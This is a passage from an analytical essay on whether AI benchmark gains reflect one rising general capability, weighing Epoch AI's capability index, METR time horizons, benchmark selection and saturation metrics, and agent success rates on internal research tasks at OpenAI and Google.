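The seven-month jump on ARC-AGI-1, from GPT-4o's 5% to o3's 75.7%, allows a rough check of this view. Epoch AI's index (ECI) gives GPT-4o a score of about 128 and o3 a score of 144 or 147, depending on the edition. Combined with ARC-AGI's fitted difficulty and slope, these values give an expected ARC-AGI-1 score of about 3% for GPT-4o and between 44% and 59% for o3. The formula therefore predicts most of the jump from the models' general capability, but o3 scored higher than predicted. The comparison is loose because the ECI values are for the o3 released in April 2025, while ARC Prize tested an earlier version. It is also not fully independent, because the index includes ARC-AGI.

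The specialised programs that reached 55.5% in the 2024 ARC contest do not fit on the scale. Ho and colleagues left out systems built around a particular benchmark, and Epoch AI warns that a specialised model can have a low ECI despite being very good in its own field. The view is about general-purpose models, but a program built only for one test can also score well on it.

### What might be pushing capability up

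The usual explanation for rising scores is that developers train models with more computation and better methods, both of which help on many kinds of task at once. 80,000 Hours reports that the computation used for training has grown more than fourfold a year, and that better methods make each unit of computation about three times as effective each year. Multiplied together, these give a twelvefold yearly increase in what Todd calls effective compute.

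Ho and colleagues try to estimate how training computation affects C using three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a family differ in size but share training methods and data. On average, ten times as much training computation adds about 0.39 units of capability. They subtract the effect of increased computation from the rise in frontier models' capability and attribute the remainder, about 0.3 units a year, to better methods. On that estimate, developers need about a sixth as much computation each year as the year before to reach the same capability.

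Quadrupling the computation adds another 0.23 units a year, so the two sources total 0.53, close to the measured 0.55. That agreement is weak support for the split, because the second part is calculated as what the first leaves over. The split is also very uncertain. Depending on the family and the fit, the yearly reduction in the computation needed, thanks to better methods, ranges from none to fiftyfold.

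Even so, this gives the view a plausible common cause, which the similarity between the curves alone does not. If the same larger training run raises a model's scores on history questions, algebra and programming, there is less need to explain each gain separately. Todd adds three more recent causes: training models to reason, letting them think for longer, and building better harnesses. He expects all of these to continue until at least 2028. He thinks money and the supply of researchers will start to limit growth around 2030, so AI will either reach AGI by about then or improve much more slowly afterwards.

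### How well one number fits

Ho and colleagues write that their formula assumes a model's capabilities can be captured by a single number, "which is of course not the case". Epoch AI also calls the assumption "over-simplified". The scale's developers chose it because hardly anyone had tried to combine so many benchmarks, and they wanted to find out whether the simplest version would be informative.

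The formula fits the scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues used the fitted C, D and α to predict each model's score on a benchmark, then compared the prediction with the real score. R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, averages 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The trend also doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. When they refitted the formula 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks, the median rise was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set.

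The formula's errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scores lower. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on images. One number cannot represent these differences in skill, but they are small compared with the gap between a model from 2023 and one from 2025.

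A good fit is also possible when the gains have separate causes. If skill in mathematics and skill in programming were unrelated, but companies happened to improve both at the same rate, newer models would score higher on both kinds of test, and a single number would predict the scores well. Factor analyses address this problem by identifying which scores vary together.

How general the measured capability is also depends on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues say that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks in general are far from covering all economically useful work. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so the organisation had to add 34 to build a separate index for that field. A rise in C is evidence of progress on tests like those in the pool, and weaker evidence of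 progress on work that resembles them less.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, raises another objection to the straight line. It argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals, as degrees Celsius do. Epoch AI intends the ECI to have them, so that going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. But that equality comes from the choice of formula. If one stretched the upper part of the scale and adjusted the curves to match, the predicted scores would be exactly the same, but progress would appear to accelerate. Whether capability appears to rise steadily therefore depends partly on the scale. This objection doesn't affect the explanation of sudden collapses, which requires only that models pass quickly through the range where a test can tell them apart.

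### Task length as a second scale

An ECI of 150 has no meaning outside the index. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a scale with a more familiar unit in its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The unit is the time skilled people need to do a task.

METR rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. To cover a wide range of lengths, it combined three sets of tasks, mostly from software work. One set has 66 single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, according to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a Second Thoughts blog post on the paper. Another set, RE-Bench, has research problems on which experts get eight hours to make progress.

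METR then gives the tasks to an AI model and records which ones it completes. Success usually becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length. With t for the human time, the curve has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% time horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is always shorter, by an amount that depends on β. For example, if a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and β is 0.7, its 80% horizon is two halvings shorter, at about 15 minutes.

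The equation has the same form as Epoch AI's, with log₂ h in place of capability and log₂ t in place of difficulty. The important difference is that Ho and colleagues infer difficulty from the AI models' scores, while METR measures it on people before any model takes the test.

On this scale, Second Thoughts reports, GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of about two seconds in 2019, GPT-4 about five minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 50 minutes in 2025. The 50 minutes is how long the tasks take a human, not Claude, and Claude fails about half of the tasks of that length. The horizon grew 1,500-fold in six years, doubling about every seven months. Because this growth is exponential, Epoch AI takes the horizon's logarithm, which rises roughly linearly, before comparing it with the ECI.

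The two scales agree well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between C and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models with both measurements, and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85. Using GPQA Diamond alone instead of C gave 0.75, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. On the fitted line, a rise of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, which means a doubling about every four months. (The main text of the paper gives five months, but its own footnote works out to four.)

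A score inferred from 38 benchmarks, including science questions and puzzles, predicted how long a software task a model could complete in METR's tests. This is some of the better evidence that one general capability is rising, since METR's tasks were not among the 38 benchmarks. The evidence is limited because the comparison covers few models, and because two measures that both rise every year will correlate strongly even if they have little else in common. Second Thoughts also objects that METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and agreement with other benchmarks does not resolve that problem.

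### What should happen if the view is right

If one general capability is rising, a model's scores on a few benchmarks should predict its score on another, including one in a different subject. A much better model should also score higher than its predecessor on most tests, except those that are already saturated or still far too hard.

If one general capability is rising, a score near zero on a test that no system has passed is weak evidence of a lasting limit. Ho and colleagues extend their trend to October 2028 and project a rise of about 1.65 units (about 39 ECI points) in three years, or three times the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. That rise would take the frontier score from 2% to 99% on a test with ARC-AGI's slope, but from 2% to only 32% on a test with WeirdML's slope. Both results are consistent with one general capability rising at the same rate, so the view by itself does not imply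 that systems will pass every test within two or three years.

Researchers cannot know a new test's slope while all its scores are close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason. Todd had a similar problem when he forecast in August 2025 that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By his own account, AI had already saturated the benchmark in September 2026. Ho and colleagues also checked what their method would have forecast in September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, and found that it would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Both forecasts got the direction of the trend right but underestimated its speed. This is a problem for a theory that relies on steady progress, but it doesn't support the expectation that the gains would stop.

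Flat scores on a test with a known, steep slope would count clearly against the view if the index rose by 30 or 40 points over the same period. So would a series of models that kept improving in mathematics and code but made no progress on tests of other work. Todd allows for something like the second outcome. He thinks AI is improving quickly in most fields, though from a lower base outside coding and mathematics. But he also writes that it might never overcome its problems with long, ill-defined work whose results are hard to verify.

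## The view that the choice of tests produces the pattern

If a piano teacher enters pupils for an exam only when they are about a year from passing it, nearly all of them will pass within about a year. Her record shows that they are improving, but it is poor evidence of how long they would need to pass an exam she never enters them for.

On the selection view, AI benchmarks work in much the same way. People see only a small share of the tests that could exist, and those are the ones most likely to show a quick rise. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the general point that people design and use benchmarks to separate current frontier models from each other and from the next few. Selection can happen when designers set a test's difficulty or pick its questions, when researchers decide which tests to keep using, and when developers decide which results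 to publish.

### Aiming just beyond current systems

A test cannot rank models if they all score zero or all score 100%. Designers therefore have a reason to look for tasks that the best systems mostly fail but may soon manage.

Some benchmark designers openly recommend choosing tests that current systems find difficult. Konwinski (2024), in *ai benchmarks should be like unit tests*, argues that the best current systems should do very badly on a good benchmark, because it will then direct research towards skills they lack. His example is SWE-bench, where the leading system at the time had solved 12.5% of the tasks and the next one 3.8%. *AutoBencher* (2024) uses a language model to search for question sets that are important, rank models in new ways and are difficult for existing models, which leaves room for later improvement.

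In the Epoch AI podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads the institute's benchmarking team, advises designers to try a task by hand on a current system before building anything. If they cannot get the system to do something people want done after half a day of trying, he says, they can build a benchmark around it. He also suggests publishing a few of the harder tasks early and moving to another project if models solve them.

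Designers can misjudge how hard a test will be for current models. MirrorCode tests whether a system can rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Epoch AI engineer Tom Adamczewski intended it to be very hard, but models saturated many of the early tasks before its release. By contrast, every frontier model scored 0% at the launch of ProgramBench, a similar test, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), though GPT-5.5 solved a task a week later.

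Ho and colleagues, however, placed models and many benchmarks on one scale and found that benchmarks had become harder over the same years that models had become more capable.

### How the starting score affects a test's lifespan

The logistic formula from the previous view gives a rough idea of how much the designer's choice matters. Suppose frontier capability rises by r = 0.6 units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, slightly above their estimate of 0.55, and a test has a slope of α = 3. (On that scale, the slope for ARC-AGI is about 5 and the slope for WeirdML about 1.9.) If the best model scores 5% at launch, the time until a model scores 90% is

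(ln 19 + ln 9) / (3 × 0.6) = 5.14 / 1.8 = 2.9 years

If the best model scores 0.1% at launch, ln 999 replaces ln 19, and the time is 9.10 / 1.8 = 5.1 years.

| Best score at launch | Years until a model scores 90% |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 |
| 20% | 2.0 |
| 5% | 2.9 |
| 1% | 3.8 |
| 0.1% | 5.1 |

AI improves at the same speed in every row of the table. If designers usually release tests when the best model scores between about 4% and 20%, those tests will last two to three years, and the regularity will partly reflect when designers choose to publish. A launch score of zero does not show how long a test will last, because the true success rate could be 1% or 0.001%. By the formula, the test would last 3.8 years in the first case and 7.6 years in the second.

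The slope also affects how quickly scores rise, and designers influence it by choosing questions of similar or mixed difficulty. The essay on the missing y-axis estimates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Raising the slope α from 3 to 4.5 cuts the time scores take to rise from 5% to 90% from 2.9 years to 1.9, even if models improve at the same rate. Scores on newer tests may therefore rise faster partly because those tests cover a narrower range of difficulty.

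The essay uses the same idea to question whether AI progress sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability began rising faster in April of that year, at 0.69 units a year instead of 0.35. Around then, researchers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the subjects that best suited the new reasoning models. Adding those tests may have skewed the scale towards what the models were already good at. WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, showed no acceleration.

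Ho and colleagues' method estimates slopes and capabilities together, so steeper tests do not necessarily make models look more capable. But the method can separate the two only by assuming that every test's curve has the same basic shape. The essay describes its account as far from conclusive, and WeirdML is a single test. The account is a reason to distrust the exact size of the acceleration, but even if it is right, there was still a substantial rise before and after 2024.

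### Removing questions that models already answer

A designer can also lower the launch score by discarding whatever current models get right. SuperGLUE did this with whole tasks. Dynabench collects examples that people write to fool current models. In the blog post *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 reports that people often tell benchmark designers to make launch scores as low as possible, and criticises doing this by filtering out every question that a baseline model solves.

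Some of a model's failures are bad luck, so a test made up of questions that one model failed can show gains without any progress in AI. Suppose a designer writes 1,000 questions, a frontier model answers 700 of them correctly, and the designer publishes only the 300 it failed. That model scores 0% on the published test. Now a second model, no better than the first, takes the same test. If all the questions are equally hard and the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the second model should raise the frontier score from 0% to 70%.

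shash42 acknowledges that those assumptions are unrealistic, because many of the discarded questions would have been easier. A milder version still produces a large jump. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions are beyond both models, and each model has a seven-in-eight chance of answering each of the other 800. The first model again answers about 700. Its 300 failures are the 200 hard questions and about 100 that it missed by chance. The second model should answer about 88 of those 100, for a score of 29% on the 300 questions.

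Unlike choosing tests just beyond the frontier, this kind of filtering can raise scores even if AI does not improve. But the effect is limited. In both examples, the second model scores no higher on the published test than the 70% it would have scored on the full set, so filtering alone cannot raise a score to 90% or more. The rise also comes mainly when the first different model takes the test, whereas scores on MMLU and MATH kept rising for years through many generations of models. shash42 names no benchmark that used question-level filtering, so the post cannot show how much filtering added to the gains from 2022 to 2025.

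### Tests that researchers stop using

Most benchmarks never become well known. Wei finds in *Successful language model evals* that, for those that did, a major paper usually claimed a victory on the test. GLUE became popular through Google's BERT model, GSM8K through a paper on chain-of-thought prompting, and MATH through Minerva. Wei, who created two fairly popular tests, usually offers to run a new test on other people's models, because they will promote the test if their model does well. If a test needs a victory to become popular, nearly every popular test will have at least one large gain in its history.

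Benchmarks that become popular early also tend to stay popular. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* describes preferential attachment, in which researchers are most likely to adopt the benchmarks that others already use.

Wei's list of reasons why tests fail gives less support to the selection view, since none of the tests he describes disappeared because AI had failed to improve on it. Some tests have too few questions, so their scores fluctuate. Others contain errors, take too much work to run, or measure something that few researchers care about. He stopped using Natural Questions, a question-answering test, once GPT-4 was more likely to be right than the answer key when the two disagreed. GLUE and SuperGLUE lost their users because systems saturated them too quickly.

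The broadest survey of what happens to benchmarks is by Ott and colleagues, who gathered 3,765 vision and language benchmarks, covering 947 kinds of task, from Papers With Code, a public collection of published results. Only 1,935 of them, or 51%, had results from three or more dates. To sort score histories by shape, Ott and colleagues needed at least five successive record scores spread over at least a year, which left 654 benchmarks, about 17% of the total. This rule excluded every test whose first score nobody beat. It was necessary for studying the shape of a curve, but it means that even this large survey mostly describes tests on which the best score kept improving.

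Researchers also concentrate on a few tests. Among language datasets whose first results came in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the rest combined.

Ott and colleagues then tracked each benchmark year by year, from its first result to its last, noting which years brought new records. New language benchmarks appeared at an increasing rate from 2015 to 2018 and spread to many more kinds of task in 2018 and 2019. The rate slowed in 2020, when new tests concentrated on inference and reasoning. They think this was probably because models were becoming more capable in those areas, which fits the idea that designers choose tests to keep up with the best models. In vision, a first wave of tests around 2013 covered sorting and labelling images, and most other kinds of task got their tests between 2015 and 2019.

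From 2019 onwards, many language benchmarks had no new records, or no results at all. If researchers were dropping the types of task on which AI had stopped improving, the inactive benchmarks should cluster in those types. Ott and colleagues found no strong clustering by type of task, and every established language task continued to have some new records. This is mild evidence against the idea that researchers drop whole types of task when AI stops improving on them. They could still have dropped difficult benchmarks within a type and kept easier ones.

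The survey cannot show how often that happened. Ott and colleagues note that a score may stop rising because methods have stopped improving, researchers have lost interest, or the test has reached its ceiling. They count a benchmark as disbanded when no further results appear, and more benchmarks entered that class in 2021 than in any other year. But their data end in mid-2022, so some of those benchmarks may have had new results later.

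Their maps of progress also don't show how good the systems became, because they show each improvement as a fraction of the gap between a test's first and last recorded scores. A test on which scores rose from 2% to 4% therefore shows the same total improvement, 100%, as one on which scores rose from 2% to 95%.

### Which results developers publish

Developers choose which benchmarks appear in their announcements. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that they can publish results only for the tests on which a new model does well, and that outside researchers have sometimes measured lower scores than the developers reported.

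*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports an admission about Llama 4, a family of models that Meta released in 2025. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If one version is better at code and another at conversation, a table of the best score on each test describes a model that nobody can use. It also makes progress look more general than it was, because no single version made all the gains.

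A developer can also help decide which tests exist. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath and then used the test to promote o3 in December 2024. Epoch AI, which built the test, had agreed with OpenAI to keep their partnership secret until then.

Developers sometimes leave out high scores as well as low ones. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* finds that recent frontier announcements favour GPQA Diamond, the expert-written questions of Humanity's Last Exam and later versions of ARC-AGI over MMLU and MATH-500, on which the best models already score near the top. This does not make the models look better than they are, but it does affect the pattern, because someone who reads only launch announcements will keep seeing tests on which scores can still rise and will seldom see one on which they have been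 flat for years.

Researchers often rely on the tests that developers choose to report. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) takes part of its sample from the release reports of five frontier models, keeping only benchmarks that at least two reports cite. The reasoning is that several developers would independently choose a test only if it were important evidence of capability. But developers might also choose a test because their models had recently improved on it.

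### Counting saturated tests

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a 2026 conference paper, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues measure more systematically how many tests have stopped separating the best models. They reviewed 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 benchmarks. They added widely cited tests and others that filled gaps, such as tests in several languages. They then removed tests with unclear scoring, too little use or no up-to-date results, which left 60, all text-based.

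For each test they took the scores of the five best models and compared the gap between the first score, s₁, and the fifth, s₅, with the expected random error in that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

Here n is the number of questions. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the first and fifth scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows.

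Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7, which 29 of the 60 tests reached. The share was 42.9% among tests less than 24 months old and 54.5% among those more than 60 months old, a difference that was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, these figures support the selection view, because nearly half of the tests more than five years old had not reached high saturation, even though the sample favoured tests that people had kept using.

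But the index measures only how closely the top scores bunch together, which they can do at any level, so it does not show whether AI has passed a test. On a test of 100 questions, the index is 0.98 if the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 88%, but also if they score 12% and 10%. The paper's definition of saturation also requires scores near the ceiling, but the index can't be used to check that condition, because its ceiling is just the best score so far. The index can also be low when the best model has nearly finished the test. If the best model scores 97% on 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 80%, the index is only 0.008.

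Another problem is that the index's formula for random error divides by the square root of n, the number of questions, instead of the usual n. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues chose this so that a few very large tests would not dominate, but it means that a test of 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. With scores of 90% and 88%, the index is 0.82 for 10,000 questions and 0.98 for 100. The paper's finding that larger tests are less saturated is therefore partly a result of the formula.

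With the usual formula, those two scores on 10,000 questions would be about 4.5 standard errors apart and the index would be practically zero. When Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues tried that formula, the order of the tests stayed similar (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of the tests stayed in the same saturation class, out of five. The ranking is therefore fairly dependable, but the count of 29 depends heavily on how they chose to measure error.

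They also found no meaningful difference between public tests and those with private questions, and concluded that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 tests were private, too few to support much of a conclusion about leaked questions. How often a test appeared in developers' reports had almost no correlation with its saturation (0.05). If developers mainly reported tests that their models were close to saturating, the correlation would probably be stronger, though the sample leaves out most of the tests that developers rarely mention.

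### Why selection cannot explain a fixed test

If AI had stopped improving in 2022, designers could still have released tests on which the best model scored 5%, but scores would have stayed close to 5%, apart from a possible jump on tests with filtered questions. In the logistic formula, designers set a test's difficulty and influence its slope, but the rate r depends on the models. If r is zero, a score that starts at 5% never reaches 90%. Designers had to write harder tests because models kept passing the old ones.

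The main reply to the selection view is that selection can explain which tests people see, but not why models pass a particular test after its questions are fixed. Frontier scores on MMLU and GPQA Diamond each rose by roughly 50 points, and choosing to look at those tests did not cause the gains. Leaked questions or training aimed at a test could have raised the scores, but those are separate explanations.

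Selection could create a false trend if scores moved at random and people remembered only the tests where scores happened to rise. But random variation usually changes scores by only a few points, and models from several companies have passed the same tests. Some of the best-known tests were also famous before models made much progress on them. ARC-AGI-1 remained a prominent challenge through four years of slow gains, though a field that discarded every test with stalled scores would have dropped it.

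Ho and colleagues tested whether developers' choices inflate the apparent gains. They compared nine benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported with ten that none had, all created in 2024 or later, and estimated each model's capability separately from the two groups. If developers were selecting or training for favourable tests, their models should look clearly more capable on the nine. The average difference was 0.12 units, or between two and three months of progress. Random divisions of the same benchmarks often produced gaps of that size (p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37).

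With only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. It would also miss a developer who reported a test only for its strong models, because a single published score was enough to put a benchmark in the first group. But an effect large enough to explain several years of gains should have been visible.

The selection view is a much stronger objection to the forecast that AI will master the remaining tests just as quickly. Even the ten benchmarks that developers ignored were tests that somebody had thought worth building and had run on many models, so they are evidence about tasks that people have already turned into usable tests. If designers usually pick tasks that AI is about two or three years from mastering, how long those tests last is a poor guide to how long AI will need for a task that nobody has managed, or wanted, to turn into a test.

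## The view that the gains are confined to tasks that can be checked

Some critics accept that AI models improved greatly between 2022 and 2025, but think the improvement is limited to tasks where the instructions are complete, the model has all the material it needs, and a computer can mark the result. Most benchmarks consist of such tasks, but much paid work does not, so scores could rise on many benchmarks while AI became only slightly more useful in ordinary jobs.

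The way developers train models is one reason to expect gains to be confined to tasks that can be checked. Developers can have a model attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times, compare each answer with the key, and adjust the model so that successful attempts become more likely. With code, they can run tests instead. There is no equally easy way to mark thousands of drafts of a letter to an angry client. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a May 2026 essay, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the methods behind the newest models probably work best in coding and mathematics, where results can be verified by exact rules. He credits much of the recent progress to verifiers and other conventional software attached to the language model, and thinks they may help less with less formal problems.

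Gains may also appear confined to checkable tasks because of how evaluators measure progress. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), points out that evaluators need tasks that a machine can score, which tilts benchmarks towards clear-cut work. If this is the only problem, models may be improving just as quickly at everything else without anyone having measured it. If the limit comes from training, they are improving more slowly elsewhere. Deciding which is true requires evidence from work that people judge and from the use of AI in real jobs.

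### What METR's tasks leave out

Much of the argument is about METR's time horizon, which rates models by the length of task they can complete. The writer Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of five ways in which its tasks differ from real work:

- A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be and how much judgement they need.
- The model does not have to cooperate or compete with anyone.
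- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- A single mistake rarely ruins the result.
- The surroundings usually stay the same unless the model changes them.

Repairing an online shop's checkout page, for example, could differ from a METR task in all five ways. A colleague may be editing the same file, customers keep placing orders during the repair, and one wrong command could delete those orders. The budget for testing may run out, and the shop's owner may dislike the repair even if it works.

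METR also broke these differences down into 16 factors and used them to score the messiness of every task that takes people a minute or longer. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been METR's main result. The result is good evidence that the models of the time struggled with messier tasks, but the newest of them came out in 2025, and a single success rate does not show how quickly models were improving. A program can score even the messier tasks, so the result cannot show how models do on work without an automatic check.

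In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) expects the problem to get worse as tasks get longer. Work that takes weeks often involves other people and changing goals, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. It is also expensive to measure. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

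The scale is already imprecise for recent models. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of about 14 hours to 8 or 20. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR updates its results, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

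### The success rate and the human times

Marcus mainly objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success but only about four hours at 80%. The odds of success were therefore four times as high on tasks a quarter as long. If the odds remain inversely proportional to task length, the horizon would be about 51 minutes at 95% success (odds of 19 to 1) and about 10 minutes at 99% (odds of 99 to 1).

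 Both figures are extrapolations, but they show how much shorter the horizon becomes when a job needs reliable results.

Requiring a higher success rate does not by itself change the trend. Marcus says METR's graph for 80% success has the same general shape as its graph for 50%, and Witkin agrees that models improve at a similar rate on both.

Witkin also distrusts the human completion times. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks and used 286 successful attempts on the 97 tasks that make up most of the scale, or about three per task. It paid by the hour, which rewards slow work, but it also paid bonuses for finishing quickly. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, METR counted only the people who succeeded within an eight-hour limit. Leaving out those who gave up probably makes hard tasks, and therefore the models' horizons, look shorter than they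 are.

These problems make it hard to know what a 16-hour horizon means, but they affect the trend less, because METR compares every model with the same human times. If all those times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error depended on task length. Suppose the times were right for one-minute tasks but four times too long for eight-hour tasks. A measured rise from one minute to eight hours would then be a real rise from one minute to two hours, or about seven doublings instead of nine.

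The same distinction between level and growth matters when comparing benchmarks with real work, because slower growth on real work would contradict a general trend but a lower level would not. Suppose agents (AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, using tools) can handle 320-minute tasks on benchmarks but only 10-minute tasks at a company. The gap is 32-fold, or five doublings. If both lengths double every four months, the agents will handle 320-minute tasks at the company in 20 months. If the length at the company doubles only once a year, that will take five years, and the benchmark length will be far greater by then.

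### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

In the most detailed comparison of this kind, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long. These estimates use a rule of thumb that the length of tasks agents complete 80% of the time doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's index, the ECI.

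The OpenAI figure comes from the company's data on how its own researchers use coding agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier judged whether the agents had done what researchers asked. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long they would probably take a person and left out those whose outcome was uncertain, so the real-work data also lacks some of the tasks that are hardest to check. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

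In November, OpenAI published a second post under the same main title, with estimates of how often agents complete tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam notes that OpenAI had updated its method, so the results in the two posts do not form a single series. He takes the Google figure from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. That chart covers only one period, so it is evidence of the level at Google but not of growth.

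Naam's 16 minutes is longer than OpenAI's own data imply. He raised the figure because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and because the agents' tools sometimes fail. If one task in ten were impossible, for example, an agent that completed 72% of all tasks would have completed 80% of the possible ones. The adjustment favours the agents, and Naam says his conclusions do not depend much on it.

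### Whether insiders are simply faster

Part of the gap exists because the measures use different people's working times. METR timed people who knew the field but had no "task-specific context", according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a retitled version of its paper on time horizons. A researcher who wrote a program last month can repair it much faster than a skilled stranger. Naam accepts that specialists may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, but says the gaps he found are larger than that.

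Dividing his gaps by ten reduces them to about 3.3-fold at OpenAI and 4.1-fold at Google. The five-point rule and Epoch AI's rate of 14 ECI points a year imply that the benchmark horizon doubles about every 4.3 months. At that pace, the full gaps amount to 21 to 23 months of progress, and the reduced gaps to seven to nine months. Ten is the top of the range, so the real delay is probably between the reduced and full estimates.

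If insiders are faster by the same factor on every task, measuring tasks in insider time shortens the horizons but doesn't change how fast they grow. If insiders' advantage is greater on long tasks, the horizons will also grow more slowly than METR's.

### Whether agents get harder tasks over time

Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the improvement. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of routine three-hour tasks and 20% of hard ones, and researchers give them only routine tasks. Later the agents reach 90% and 40%, and researchers give them four hard tasks for every routine one. The measured success rate falls from 80% to 50%, even though the agents have improved at both kinds of task.

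There is some evidence for such a change, since OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by how long they take humans corrects for the extra length, but not for other kinds of difficulty. The bias can also go the other way, because researchers may learn what agents do well and give them more of it. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate could explain part of the rise in success. The objection therefore makes the growth rate less certain, but doesn't establish whether it is too low or too high.

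### How fast success grew at OpenAI

Naam argues that AI performance on real work is both lower than on benchmarks and improving more slowly. He finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than expected from the benchmark trend. If he is right, this is the strongest evidence that gains are confined to checkable tasks.

The result is different at lower success rates. In March, agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they completed 35% of tasks about twice as long. The task length at which they succeed 30% of the time, for example, must therefore have more than doubled in seven months.

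Fitting METR's type of curve to the four percentages gives a rough estimate of the 50% horizon. With the tasks placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the two ranges on a doubling scale, the estimate is about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling about every five months. That is slightly slower than the 4.3 months implied by Epoch AI's figures. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen faster, by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. By the same rule, that implies a doubling every 3.7 months.

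On the same fitted curves, the 80% horizon rises by only about 30% in those seven months. This estimate is weak because it extrapolates far below both measured ranges of task length, but it agrees with Naam's finding. Both results are possible if agents became much better at long tasks but still failed a fair share of short ones. Missing context and unclear instructions could cause such failures however short the task is.

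Naam's data also cover a brief and unusual period. The benchmark trend predicts only about one doubling in four months, so a small error in the success rates could hide much of that growth. In July OpenAI shut down part of its training system after a security incident and then restored it with heavy restrictions, which may have made some tasks harder for agents. The data are better evidence of a lasting gap in reliability than of slow growth overall, and they come from a single company.

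### Success by kind of work

At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. If automatic checking mattered most, they should have done best at writing code. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

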